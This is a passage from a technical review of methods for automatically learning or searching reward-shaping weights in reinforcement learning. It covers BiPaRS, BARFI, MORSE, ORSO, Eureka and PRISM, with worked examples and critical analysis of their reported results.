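dθ\*/dw = −(∂²G/∂θ²)⁻¹ ∂²G/∂θ∂w

The mixed derivative on the right measures how the shaped reward's gradient with respect to the policy parameters changes when the weights change. The matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, measures how that gradient changes when the policy parameters themselves change.

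A policy with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which no program can invert directly. The usual way round this is the Neumann series, the matrix version of 1/(1 − x) = 1 + x + x² + … Write M for −∂²G/∂θ², whose eigenvalues are positive at a well-defined maximum. Then

M⁻¹ = η [I + (I − ηM) + (I − ηM)² + …]

The series converges if ηλ lies between 0 and 2 for every eigenvalue λ of M, so the scale η must be small enough for the largest eigenvalue and M must have no flat directions. Each term requires only the product of M with a vector, which software can compute with roughly as much computation as a few ordinary gradients. In practice the program stops after a few terms, which makes the estimate least accurate in directions where the shaped reward is nearly flat.

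### One parameter and one weight

Let θ be the vigour of the legged robot's gait, from 0 for lying still to 1 for a flat-out gallop. One heuristic term favours saving effort and another favours speed:

G = −θ² − w(θ − 1)²

Setting the derivative −2θ − 2w(θ − 1) to zero gives an inner optimum of θ\* = w/(1 + w). The Hessian is the single number −2(1 + w), and the mixed derivative at the optimum is 2/(1 + w), so

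dθ\*/dw = 1/(1 + w)²

At w = 0.2 the robot settles at θ = 0.167, and the derivative of θ with respect to w is 0.69. With η = 0.1, one term of the Neumann series gives 0.17, six terms give 0.56, and the full series gives the exact value.

Now suppose the robot succeeds only if θ lands within 0.05 of 0.5, which requires a weight between about 0.82 and 1.22. At w = 0.2, the policy is at θ = 0.167, where it and every nearby policy fail. The factor ∂J/∂θ is therefore zero, and multiplying it by 0.69 gives the outer loop a zero gradient. The implicit function theorem still correctly gives how the policy would move as w changes, but not which direction would improve J. Adding the task reward to G wouldn't help a learner that follows gradients, because that reward is just as flat there.

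A smooth score changes this. If J = −(θ − 0.5)², the outer gradient at w = 0.2 is 0.67 × 0.69 ≈ 0.46. With a step size of 1, four updates move the weight from 0.20 to 0.66, 0.74, 0.79 and then 0.82, where the robot succeeds. For the real robot, though, the designer can't define a smooth score without knowing the exchange rate between distance and torque, which the tuning was meant to find.

Randomness in the policy partly softens the pass-or-fail test. Suppose each attempt lands at θ plus normally distributed noise. The noise lowers G equally for every θ, so the inner optimum doesn't change, but some attempts now succeed by luck.

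| Standard deviation of the noise | Success rate at w = 0.2 | Outer gradient at w = 0.2 | Success rate at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 1 in 137 million | 0.0000006 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 450 | 0.05 | 38% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 0.18 | 13% |

At 0.1 the gradient is large enough to follow in principle. But four out of five batches of 100 episodes will contain no success, and the gradient estimated from each of those will be exactly zero. More noise makes the gradient easier to find but the final policy worse, so the designer would have to reduce the noise as the weight improves.

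### BiPaRS

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, applied the bi-level formulation to a hint that may be good or bad. Their method, BiPaRS, trains the agent on

r(s, a) + z(s, a) · f(s, a)

where f is the designer's fixed hint and z is a learned function that gives a separate weight for every state and action. The program alternates between updating the policy on this reward and updating z to raise the task return.

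Hu and colleagues propose three ways to estimate how z affects the policy. *Explicit mapping* feeds the weights to the policy as an extra input, so the program can differentiate the policy's output with respect to them. *Meta-gradient learning* looks only at the latest policy update. If that update was θ′ = θ + α ∂G/∂θ, and the old θ counts as a constant, then

dθ′/dw = α ∂²G/∂θ∂w

An *incremental* version also remembers how earlier weights shaped the old θ. It keeps a running estimate D of dθ/dw and revises it after each update:

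D ← (I + α ∂²G/∂θ²) D + α ∂²G/∂θ∂w

In the one-parameter example with α = 0.1, meta-gradient learning gives 0.17 every time, while the incremental estimate rises from 0.17 to 0.29, 0.39 and so on towards 0.69. These values are the partial sums of the Neumann series. As long as the policy is at the inner optimum, meta-gradient learning keeps one term and the incremental version adds another at each update. The incremental version is more accurate, but it requires D, which has an entry for every pair of a policy parameter and a parameter of z.

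The main tests used CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The task reward was −1 when the pole fell and 0 otherwise. A helpful hint added 0.1 to the reward for pushes that reduced the pole's tilt. With discrete pushes, PPO without the hint levelled off at about 170 steps, and all methods that used it came close to 200. With continuous pushes, the hint mattered less, but the meta-gradient version of BiPaRS still raised the hint's average weight from 1 to 1.5, and the incremental version raised it to 1.8.

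Then they reversed the hint, so that it gave a penalty of 0.1 for every helpful push. Agents that just added it to the task reward did badly throughout. With continuous pushes, explicit mapping recovered to 130 steps and the other two versions to about 180. Their average weights turned negative, which made the harmful hint useful again. New agents that started with these learned weights learned much faster than the first ones and ended up better than PPO alone.

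A simple baseline with one learned weight for all states beat every version of BiPaRS in both tests. That is unsurprising, because each hint was either helpful in every state or harmful in every state. BiPaRS did better than the baseline when the hint helped if the pole leaned right but hurt if it leaned left.

Although CartPole's task reward comes at most once per episode, it is much more informative than the legged robot's. An untrained agent receives it in nearly every episode, and with discounting, a late fall is penalized less than an early one. The outer loop therefore has different returns to compare from the start.

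Five further tests used simulated MuJoCo robots with their usual dense task rewards and a hint that favoured an average torque below 0.25 per joint. On the hopper, the two meta-gradient versions did far better than the alternatives. They first reduced the torque, then increased it again once low torque turned out to reduce the task reward. This was the right outcome in that test because the hint was only meant to help with the task. But if a designer wants a gentle gait for its own sake and the task reward doesn't include it, the outer loop will remove the torque penalty as soon as doing so increases the task reward.

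### BARFI

The method in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023), called BARFI, gives the outer loop more to adjust. In its most general form the agent trains on

φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) · r + φ₃(s) · f

The outer loop can change the weights on the task reward and the hint f in each state, and it creates its own reward, φ₁. It also learns the discount factor γ that the inner loop uses, and it maximises J − λγ, where λ is a constant. The penalty on γ favours rewards that soon reflect whether an action was good, since a policy trained with a small γ can do well only with such rewards.

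BARFI uses the implicit gradient with a Neumann series. It first trains the policy on the plain sum of task reward and hint for 30 to 150 episodes. It then repeatedly collects three new episodes, updates the reward and makes 15 policy updates on stored episodes. Each cycle starts from the previous policy.

The outer gradient can also vanish because a small change in the reward often leaves the best policy unchanged, which the one-parameter example doesn't show. Among the three invented gaits from the first section, the gallop scores highest for every w below 1.5, so dθ\*/dw is zero throughout that range. Gupta and colleagues fix this by adding a penalty on large policy parameters, or a bonus for randomness, to the inner objective. For example, if the robot chooses each gait with a probability proportional to exp(score/4), it walks in 12 per cent of attempts at w = 1 and 23 per cent at w =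 1.2, and the outer loop can detect the improvement. The penalty doesn't help when the policy responds smoothly but every nearby policy fails, as at w = 0.2 in the earlier example. A bonus for randomness may help there, within the limits shown in the noise table.

The table compares BARFI with two simpler ways of using the same hints. CartPole scores run up to 500. Mountain Car gives a reward of 1 for reaching the hilltop and 0 otherwise.

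| Training signal | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, bad hint | Mountain Car, good hint | Mountain Car, partly useful hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Task reward plus hint | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Hint used as a potential | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI loses little performance when the hint is good and avoids a severe loss when it is bad. The row for potentials is less informative than it looks. In CartPole, the hint adds 5 when the agent chooses the same action as a good controller, and the standard guarantee doesn't cover a potential that depends on actions in this way. With γ = 0.99, an agent that chooses correctly twice in a row receives 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05, so the good hint, used as a potential, discourages good actions and the bad one encourages them.

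In a grid world with 100 points for the goal and 50 for each visit to the centre, agents trained on the plain sum circled around the centre. BARFI learned to penalise entering the centre. On the simulated half-cheetah, BARFI also worked with a control cost four times the usual size, which stopped agents trained on the plain sum from learning at all. That test used a dense task reward and a single weight for the cost.

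The Neumann series may contribute less to these results than the derivation suggests. The selected settings used six terms, with η at 0.0005 in three of the four environments. With that η, the six terms add up to 0.0030 for an eigenvalue of 2.4, whose true inverse is 0.42, and to 0.0026 for an eigenvalue of 100, whose true inverse is 0.01. Unless the eigenvalues are in the many hundreds, the series does little more than multiply by a constant, and BARFI's gradient is then close to the one-term estimate that BiPaRS uses.

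BARFI also requires hand-tuning. It has ten settings that plain REINFORCE lacks, including the learning rates for the reward and the discount factor, the number of Neumann terms and the length of the warm-up. Gupta and colleagues searched over ranges of most of them, and the whole study used the equivalent of 15 to 16 years of computing on a single processor thread.

### Avoiding second derivatives

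Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, replace the Hessian with a comparison between two policies. The idea is to let the policy deviate slightly from the inner optimum, at a price. For a large number K, the algorithm maximises

J(π) − K [G(π₁, w) − G(π, w)]

where π₁ is the policy that maximises G. Let π₂ be the policy that maximises the whole expression, which is the same as maximising G + J/K. For a shaped reward, the outer gradient is then approximately

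K [F(π₂) − F(π₁)]

where F is the total amount of the shaping term that a policy collects before weighting. The algorithm raises the term's weight if a little extra emphasis on the task makes the agent collect more of it. In the one-parameter example with the smooth score, w = 0.2 and K = 100, the two policies settle at 0.1667 and 0.1694. The formula gives 0.458, compared with an exact gradient of 0.463. With the pass-or-fail test, the second policy doesn't move and the formula gives zero.

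Earlier methods of this kind trained both policies nearly to completion before each change to the weights. Zeng and colleagues update the weights, policies and value estimates at every step, with the smallest step sizes for the weights. They also add a bonus for randomness to the inner objective so that it has a single best policy, and they shrink the bonus towards zero as K grows.

They prove that the smallest expected squared outer gradient over the first k steps shrinks at least as fast as k^(−1/10), apart from logarithmic factors. Under this bound, reducing it tenfold can take ten billion times as many steps. If the bonus for randomness stays fixed, the rate improves to k^(−1/3) and that factor falls to a thousand, but the weights suit an agent that earns extra reward for acting randomly.

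The proof covers finite sets of states and actions and requires smooth rewards and a smooth outer objective. It also assumes that the inner gradient is small only near the best policy. Two other conditions are more troublesome. Episodes must have some minimum chance of starting in each state, so some begin right next to the goal, which removes much of the difficulty of a sparse reward. The Hessian must also be invertible for all policy parameters. The softmax policies in the analysis cannot satisfy this condition as stated, because adding the same number to every action's score in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so the objective is flat in that direction and the Hessian is not invertible. Fixing one score per state would remove this particular problem.

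The theorem guarantees only a point where the outer gradient is zero. The weights there may not be good, because the gradient is also zero in a region where every policy fails. Zeng and colleagues list reward shaping as an application, but neither of their experiments had a rare task reward. In one, they placed a goal in a 10-by-10 grid, and in the other, they trained a small language model to write cheerful tweets.

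### Stopping the inner loop early

The implicit gradient is exact only if the inner loop has converged, and practical methods update the weights before then. Judging weights by a policy that is still improving favours weights that work quickly. In the one-parameter example, suppose the policy starts at θ = 0 and makes only five updates with a step size of 0.05. With the right weight, w = 1, θ reaches 0.34 and the policy fails. With w = 1.7, θ reaches 0.50 and the policy succeeds, so the outer loop favours 1.7. If training then continues at that weight, θ rises to 0.63 and the policy fails.

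BiPaRS and BARFI reduce this bias by continuing from the previous policy instead of starting again. If the weights change slowly, the policy stays close to the inner optimum, provided the optimum also moves smoothly. If a slightly larger torque penalty makes walking better than galloping, a robot that already gallops may need thousands of episodes to learn to walk, and until then the outer loop's updates don't reflect the improvement.

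### Weights that can write their own reward

A separate weight for each state and action can turn a hint into almost any reward function. Wherever the hint f isn't zero, setting the weight z = (g − r)/f makes the agent train on any chosen reward g. BARFI doesn't need the hint for this, because φ₁ is an unconstrained reward term. Gupta and colleagues prove that a flexible enough reward can reproduce the task's unbiased policy gradient even with a discount factor of zero. The learned reward in their proof contains the long-run task value of every action, so finding that reward amounts to solving the task.

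This flexibility lets the outer loop correct a hint that is wrong in some places, but the designer's knowledge no longer limits what the loop has to learn. When one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, each bit of information takes almost 90 attempts. Deciding independently in each of 1,000 states whether to keep or drop the hint would therefore take nearly 90,000 attempts, even if no information were wasted. A network that treats similar states alike needs fewer attempts, but it may spread a mistake from one state to its neighbours. Weights that vary between states can also create profitable loops, as in the example with states A and B, even if the original hint was potential-based.

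When task reward is scarce, it is probably better to learn one weight per term than a weight function, as the single-weight baseline in CartPole suggests. For the legged robot, that would mean learning two or three numbers.

### An outer loop without successes

These methods can't learn even two or three weights if the robot never succeeds. All the estimators in BiPaRS and BARFI multiply the policy's response to the weights by a gradient of the task return, and Zeng and colleagues' formula compares policies that differ only because one of them also pursues the task return. If every attempt fails, the task return doesn't indicate how to change the weights, so they stay where they are or drift with the errors in the value estimates.

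The experiments mostly avoid this situation. CartPole and the MuJoCo robots provide task reward from the beginning. Mountain Car gives reward only for success, but even an agent trained on the plain sum with the partly useful hint reached the hilltop in 63 per cent of attempts, so BARFI's warm-up on the same sum probably gave it some successes to start from. Its outer loop then turned a mediocre policy into a good one, which is different from finding the first success. If a robot starts at w = 0.2 and needs 0.82, something other than the gradient has to move the weight, so Xie and colleagues' method, MORSE, adds a search over weights.

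## Searching for weights when the gradient fails

MORSE (Multi-Objective Reward Shaping with Exploration) follows the outer-loop gradient while the agent is improving and jumps to new weights when progress stalls. Xie and colleagues motivate it with a small balancing task in which adding random jumps worked better than following the gradient alone.

### A balancing task with a harmful hint

The agent has to balance a pole on a cart for 100 steps while moving the cart to the right. Its reward has four terms:

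- 100 for surviving all 100 steps, which is the task reward
- 1 for each step survived
- 1 for each step on which the cart's position is above 0.5
- −1 for each action that matches the choice of a stabilising controller

The penalty applies to exactly the actions that keep the pole up. If it has the same weight as the survival reward, the two terms sum to zero for an agent that copies the controller.

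Xie and colleagues ran ten trials of each method, with REINFORCE in the inner loop and a network that sets the weights in each state. Gradient updates alone reached a success rate of 30 per cent. Resetting the weight network to random values after every five gradient updates raised this to 50 per cent, about the same as the best fixed weights from a grid search. If each trial ended in either complete success or complete failure, the gain was two trials out of ten, which could easily be chance.

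They also measured how success depends on the weights for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot with rewards for staying upright and moving forward and a penalty for effort. They drew about 100 random weightings, trained a separate policy with each, compressed the three weights into two coordinates and interpolated between the results. The resulting success surface has many peaks, so an outer loop that only moves uphill can get stuck on a low one.

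Some of these peaks may not be real. Compressing three numbers into two can place quite different weightings side by side, and each point comes from a single training run, so it depends partly on luck. If every good weighting works in seven runs out of ten, about three in ten points will look like holes even in a region where all the weightings are equally good. Jumping to new weights would help in that case too, because MORSE also restarts the policy and the new run may succeed by chance. None of the later experiments checks this by restarting the policy with its old weights.

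### How MORSE chooses new weights

MORSE trains the policy on the current shaped reward and periodically adjusts the weights with the implicit gradient, as BARFI does. At longer intervals it checks whether the success rate, P, has risen by at least a set amount. If it hasn't, MORSE abandons the current weights with probability 1 − P, so a policy that always fails loses its weights at the next check.

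Policies that succeed only some of the time may lose good weights. A policy stuck at 90 per cent success has a 65 per cent chance of losing its weights within ten checks, so a designer should save the best policy found so far.

To choose new weights, MORSE draws 1,000 candidates at random from the allowed range and scores each for novelty. The score works like random network distillation, but with reward weights in place of the agent's observations, so weightings unlike those already used tend to score higher. MORSE then picks candidate i with probability

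exp(10Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(10Vⱼ)

where Vᵢ is the candidate's novelty score. A lead of 0.1 in the score makes a candidate 2.7 times as likely to win, but a lead of 0.01 makes it only about 10 per cent more likely. If all the prediction errors are small, the search is therefore close to random sampling.

In the earlier example with one weight, the robot started at w = 0.2 and succeeded only with w between about 0.82 and 1.22. If the allowed range is 0 to 2, those weights make up a fifth of it, so random jumps take five attempts on average to find one, and they need neither a gradient nor an earlier success.

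After each jump, MORSE resets the whole actor (the network that chooses actions) and the last layer of the critic to new random parameters. It does this because a policy that has trained for a long time usually settles on a few actions and rarely tries others, so it would respond slowly to a new reward. But the reset means that every new weighting requires training a policy almost from scratch.

### Tests on artificial landscapes

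Xie and colleagues first tested the search without reinforcement learning. They replaced the training runs with formulas that assign every pair of weights a score between 0 and 1, and gave the search 100 steps to find the highest score. Some of the score landscapes were smooth with several hills, some came from a random neural network, and the ones most like an extremely sparse task reward had only a few sharp spikes.

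| Search method | Spiky | Smooth | Neural network | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 0.200 | 0.832 | 0.945 | 0.659 | 0.432 |
| Jump after every ten updates | 0.102 | 0.690 | 0.695 | 0.496 | 0.393 |
| MORSE | 0.873 | 0.799 | 0.946 | 0.873 | 0.254 |
| MORSE with random sampling | 0.701 | 0.872 | 0.946 | 0.840 | 0.320 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.302 | 0.711 | 0.770 | 0.594 | 0.388 |
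| Covariance matrix adaptation | 0.801 | 0.698 | 0.932 | 0.810 | 0.330 |

The last two rows show standard methods that test weightings in batches, here of five, and use the best two from each batch to guide the next.

Checking performance before jumping matters most, because without that check the search kept leaving good weights and scored lower than the gradient alone. The novelty score adds much less. MORSE averaged 0.873, barely above the 0.840 for random sampling, and on smooth landscapes it scored lower than both random sampling and the gradient alone.

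MORSE's lead over random sampling comes entirely from the spiky landscapes, where it seems to depend on very few runs. The standard deviations there match ten results per method, almost all close to 0 or 1, with two successes for the gradient alone, seven for random sampling and about nine for MORSE. Chance is unlikely to explain MORSE's lead over the gradient alone, but it could plausibly explain the lead over random sampling. Independent restarts would do just as well as MORSE did. A run of 100 steps with a jump after every ten allows ten starts. If one start in five leads to a spike, as the gradient-only result suggests, at least one of ten independent starts will do so 89 per cent of the time.

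### Eight robot tasks

The main experiments used eight simulated tasks, each with two to nine shaping terms. A half-cheetah, a hopper and a walker had to move forward, and a quadcopter had to fly to a target. A four-legged Unitree A1 had to follow commanded velocities in two versions of the task. A robot arm had to reach a position in one task and lift a cube in another.

Over eight runs per method, MORSE did better than gradient updates alone, which Xie and colleagues treat as equivalent to BARFI, and came close to policies trained with expert-tuned weights. When the weights could range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, gradient updates alone did much worse on the half-cheetah, hopper and walker, while MORSE did about as well as before. But half of the weightings in the wider range reward the robot for moving backwards. Designers normally know which sign a term should have, so this comparison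 exaggerates the difficulty of their problem.

The success criteria also depended on already having a good reward. Xie and colleagues trained a policy with the expert weights, measured its behaviour and set the thresholds so that the policy would pass more than 90 per cent of the time. This guarantees that at least one weighting can pass. A designer with a new robot has no such guarantee. For some tasks, such as the faster-gallop version of the legged robot, no weight on the penalty selects the right behaviour.

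If Xie and colleagues measured effort in the standard way, the half-cheetah, hopper and walker could meet the effort limits in the success criteria even with every motor at full power. The standard simulators measure effort as the sum of the squared motor commands, each between −1 and 1, multiplied by 0.1 for the half-cheetah and 0.001 for the other two. The half-cheetah and the walker have six motors each, so their highest possible scores are 0.6 and 0.006, which are exactly their limits. The hopper's highest possible score is below its limit.

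The Unitree A1 task, with nine reward terms, is the most demanding test of the search. MORSE checked progress every 250 epochs over 5,000 epochs, so it could try only about 20 weightings. Working weightings can't have been very rare, because about one in seven has to work for 20 random weightings to include a working one 95 per cent of the time. Gradient updates may, however, turn some near misses into successes.

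The scale of the reward terms probably helped MORSE. The expert weight on squared joint acceleration is 0.00000025, but a weight drawn evenly from 0 to 1 falls below even 0.001 only once in 1,000 draws on average. MORSE would have had little chance of finding good weights in 20 attempts unless the terms already had suitable scales, and choosing those scales is a large part of tuning a reward by hand.

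Xie and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on the half-cheetah, hopper and walker, using the wider range. Performance fell when they removed the gradient updates, the performance check or the policy reset. Replacing novelty with random sampling made little difference for the hopper, where many weightings work, but slowed the search for the walker. Varying the gradient's learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.01 had little effect, which they attribute to limits on the size of each update.

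The interval between checks mattered a great deal. If it is too short, MORSE rejects good weights before the policy has had time to learn from them, and if it is too long, few weightings get a trial. In a run of 20 million simulation steps, an interval of 10 epochs allows about 120 trials of 160,000 steps each, while an interval of 200 allows about six trials of 3.3 million. MORSE replaces several numbers that need tuning with this interval, which is still hard to set because the right value depends on how long a policy takes to learn under good weights, and the designer doesn't know that in advance.

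Each complete run took less than 90 minutes on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Xie and colleagues then made the quadcopter task harder by randomly varying the quadcopter's mass and starting pose, and trained new policies using the weights from eight MORSE runs. These policies did about as well as those trained with the expert weights.

The MORSE paper does not compare its method with constrained methods such as HEPO. HEPO trains only two policies, whereas MORSE may train dozens one after another. A comparison on the same tasks would show whether searching for weights is worth the extra training.

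### Using the scores of earlier candidates

MORSE ignores how well earlier weightings did when it chooses the next one. Bayesian optimisation uses those scores. As *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) explains, the method usually fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. For each untried weighting w, this model gives a predicted score μ(w) and an uncertainty σ(w). An acquisition function combines them, for example as

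μ(w) + κσ(w)

where the constant κ sets how much the search favours uncertain weightings. The program next tests the weighting with the highest value. The paper applies this to the weights that distribute a language model's reward over individual tokens.

MORSE did worse on the half-cheetah, hopper and walker when Xie and colleagues replaced its novelty scores with Bayesian optimisation. The Bayesian optimiser had at most a few dozen scores to learn from, each from a single training run, which may have been too few for a reliable model.

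Any search also needs a range for each weight. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) tunes the weights together with the learning algorithm's settings, which makes sense because the best reward depends strongly on those settings. Practitioners usually know roughly how important each term is but struggle to set exact ratios, so each range runs from zero to the next power of ten above the default weight. A default of 1.5 gives a range of 0 to 10. But the upper end is never below 1, so a default of 0.0002 gives a range of 0 to 1, which is far too wide if the program samples it evenly. Sampling the power of ten instead would find the right order of magnitude much sooner.

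Stopping early on candidates that do badly also saves training. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice between reward functions as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines while playing them. Each candidate reward has its own policy. The program repeatedly picks a candidate, trains its policy for a hundredth of a normal training run and measures the task reward. The best selection rule in the paper's tests keeps the accumulated shortfall roughly equal across candidates, so poor candidates receive little training.

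Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six simulated tasks with sets of 4, 8 or 16 reward functions written by GPT-4. With enough computing for 15 full training runs, ORSO earned 56 per cent more task reward than training each candidate to the end. Training every candidate fully took up to eight graphics processors in parallel to reach the level of human-designed rewards as fast as ORSO did with one.

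To prove their guarantee for ORSO, Zhang and colleagues assume that one candidate reward is at least as good as all the others after any equal amount of training. This rules out a reward that starts slowly and later overtakes the early leader, although they use such a case to motivate the method. The guarantee also compares ORSO with training on the best candidate alone, so it is of little use if every candidate is bad.

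### Language models that write the reward

A search over weights can't add a term that the designer forgot. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the whole reward function as Python code from a task description and part of the simulator's source code. Eureka trains a policy with each of 16 versions and selects the one with the highest task score. It then gives GPT-4 that version's code and a record of how each term and the task score changed during training, and asks for 16 improved versions. Each search has five such rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, or 400 training runs. Each search took less than a day on eight A100 graphics processors.

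The Eureka paper reports that Eureka outperformed expert-written rewards on 83 per cent of 29 tasks. This figure appears to include ties, since Eureka matched or beat the experts on 24 tasks, made up of all 9 in one group and 15 of 20 in the other. Eureka had an advantage because it could choose from hundreds of rewards, while the experts had one per task. However, the learning algorithm's settings favoured the experts, as they were ones that worked well with the experts' rewards.

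Without the record of individual terms, the average score on the group of nine tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. The language model can infer from a task score that a reward is bad, but the record may show the specific problem, for example that one term is much larger than the rest.

Later systems make more use of earlier attempts. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the reward functions in a tree, where each branch is a series of revisions. The program chooses which function to revise based on the task scores along its branch and how often it has already explored that branch. The language model may then change the terms or the weights, combine successful functions, or try something quite different. RF-Agent did better than earlier methods on 17 robot tasks.

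*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of separate reward terms instead of revising whole reward functions. The weight on each term combines the language model's estimate of its importance with the correlation between the term's value and the task score during training. If every new version of the pool does clearly worse than the best one so far, the program returns to the previous pool. MLREF beat strong earlier methods by 25.2 per cent on locomotion tasks and 6.6 per cent on manipulation tasks, and its results varied less from round to round.

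However, correlation with the task score may be a poor guide to a penalty's weight. As the legged robot learns to cover more ground, its torque may rise, so the torque penalty would correlate negatively with the task score. MLREF would then reduce the penalty's weight, even though the robot may need the penalty to keep its torque below 45 Nm.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* tests generated rewards on grid-world tasks where reward is closer to extremely sparse. On DoorKey-8×8, a version of the key-and-door task from the PBIM experiments, agents without shaping succeeded in 2.3 per cent of episodes. A single reward written by Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the average to 58.3 per cent, but individual results varied widely. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5 per cent of the time. After up to three revisions based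 on short training runs and warnings about common mistakes, average success reached 97.6 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for a hand-written reward.

Much of this improvement came from better instructions. In another comparison, the first version already had a full description of the environment and the same general warnings. The table shows average success rates over ten runs. KeyCorridor is a harder search for a key.

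| Language model | DoorKey-8×8, first version | DoorKey-8×8, revised | KeyCorridor, first version | KeyCorridor, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences between first and revised versions was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. With the same number of model calls and training episodes, a simple search in which Haiku wrote two rewards and then two revisions of the better one did at least as well as the diagnostic method. Using language models on small tasks therefore takes little compute, at most four calls and 4,500 episodes on an ordinary processor.

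### When every candidate scores zero

If no policy ever succeeds, MORSE keeps jumping to new weights, because its novelty score doesn't depend on the task reward. This is an advantage over methods that only follow a gradient, but the search works best with few weights. If each of nine weights has to fall in the right fifth of its range, only about one weighting in two million works.

Novelty can also steer the search away from a good weighting. Suppose MORSE tries one but the policy fails, through bad luck or because the interval was too short. The predictor then trains on that weighting, which lowers the novelty of everything near it. This makes MORSE less likely to return there, whereas random sampling would be as likely to return as before.

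Bayesian optimisation behaves much like novelty search here. The predicted score is zero everywhere, so only the uncertainty matters, and it is greatest far from earlier attempts. After failures at w = 0.2 and w = 1.6 in a range of 0 to 2, the next choice would be around 0.9. That would solve the one-weight example, but with nine weights there are far too many gaps to fill.

ORSO can't rank candidates that all score zero, and dividing the training between them may prevent the first success. Suppose the budget is five full training runs, and only one of 16 candidate rewards is good, leading to its first success 40 per cent of the way through a run. An even split gives each candidate 31 per cent of a run, so none succeeds. Training five randomly chosen candidates to the end would include the good one 31 per cent of the time. ORSO can use the language model to generate a new set of rewards,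 but there is no successful example to start from.

Eureka's instructions tell the language model that if success rates stay near zero, "you must rewrite the entire reward function". At that point, Eureka's record of individual reward terms can still show that a term never changes or is much larger than the others, but it can't show whether improving those terms would lead to success. In a pen-spinning task, a simulated hand trained from scratch with a Eureka reward couldn't complete a single cycle. It learned to spin the pen only after practising an easier task, turning the pen to random orientations.

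RF-Agent's design accounts for near-zero early scores. It asks the language model to describe how an expert would do the task and to estimate how likely each reward is to produce an expert policy. This estimate can rank rewards that have all failed, but it comes from the same model that wrote them, so the same misunderstanding may affect both the rewards and the estimate. MLREF also has to rely on the model's assessment, because a correlation with a task score that never changes is undefined. Returning to an earlier pool, as MLREF does, doesn't help either, because no new pool can score below zero.

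Language models can nevertheless draw on knowledge of the task, which a search over numbers lacks. The first rewards DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote, before receiving any feedback from training, led to 99.5 per cent success on DoorKey-8×8. This may partly reflect familiarity with a well-known benchmark. But on BlockedUnlockPickup, where the agent must move a ball, find a key, open a door and pick up a box, neither Haiku's rewards nor a hand-written one raised success above 1 per cent within 3,000 episodes.

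## Learning trade-offs when one objective is rarely rewarded

When every objective matters in its own right, a designer wants a set of policies along the Pareto front instead of one high success rate. These policies can neglect a rarely rewarded objective, which is easy to miss if they still perform reasonably well on the others. Policies for four simulated robots neglected forward movement when van der Knaap and colleagues withheld the reward for it until the end of each episode. Their method, PRISM, estimates how much of the delayed total each step earned.

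### Splitting a total into steps

PRISM starts by recording episodes in which the robot acts at random. A neural network takes the state, the action and the dense rewards at one step, and predicts the missing reward for that step. The dense rewards are useful inputs because, for example, a step with a high motor cost may also have moved the robot a long way. Training minimises the following error, summed over the recorded episodes:

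(sum of the predicted rewards − observed total)²

The robot then learns from the true dense rewards and the predictions, which replace the delayed reward. As its policy improves, the program collects new episodes and updates the network.

The error depends only on the total, so many splits fit equally well. Suppose an episode consists of three actions, A, B and C, and earns a total reward of 6. The table shows three ways to divide the 6, and what each implies for two episodes that were not in the network's training data.

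| Split | A | B | C | Total for A, B, C | Total for A, A, A | Total for C, C, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Even split | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Misplaced split | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 3 |

All three splits have zero error on the recorded episode. An agent trained on the even split has no reason to prefer one action over another. An agent trained on the misplaced split learns to repeat A and earns 3, when repeating C would have earned 12.

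More episodes rule out some ways of splitting the total reward between steps. Once the training data includes A, A, A with a reward of 3, the network can no longer fit the data by assigning 4 to A. If it fitted every possible episode exactly, any two remaining splits could differ only by amounts that sum to zero over each complete episode. Without discounting, such differences are potential-based, so they wouldn't change which policies are best. But the network is fitted only to the episodes collected, and random actions may almost never produce C, C, C.

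Discounting also matters because the network matches undiscounted totals. In an episode of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, a reward on the first step counts over 20,000 times as much as the same reward on the last step.

Van der Knaap and colleagues found that how the reward is split within an episode matters. They split each episode's total reward across its steps using random weights that summed to one, so the total was still correct. On the hopper, walker and half-cheetah, this random split gave a smaller hypervolume than leaving the reward at the end of the episode.

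These tests were fairly easy for the network. The hidden reward is for moving forward, and the robot's forward velocity is part of its state, so the network mainly had to learn which input to copy. PRISM also recovered well when the control cost was delayed instead, but that cost depends only on the action, which is another input. A pass-or-fail reward is much harder to reconstruct. If the legged robot fails in every recorded episode, all the totals are zero, and a network that always predicts zero fits them perfectly.

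### The symmetry term

PRISM's other component penalises policies that don't treat mirrored states alike. For the hopper, walker and half-cheetah, the mirrored state reverses the sign of every joint angle and joint speed but keeps the torso's measurements. The policy should then reverse the sign of every motor command:

π(mirrored state) = mirrored π(state)

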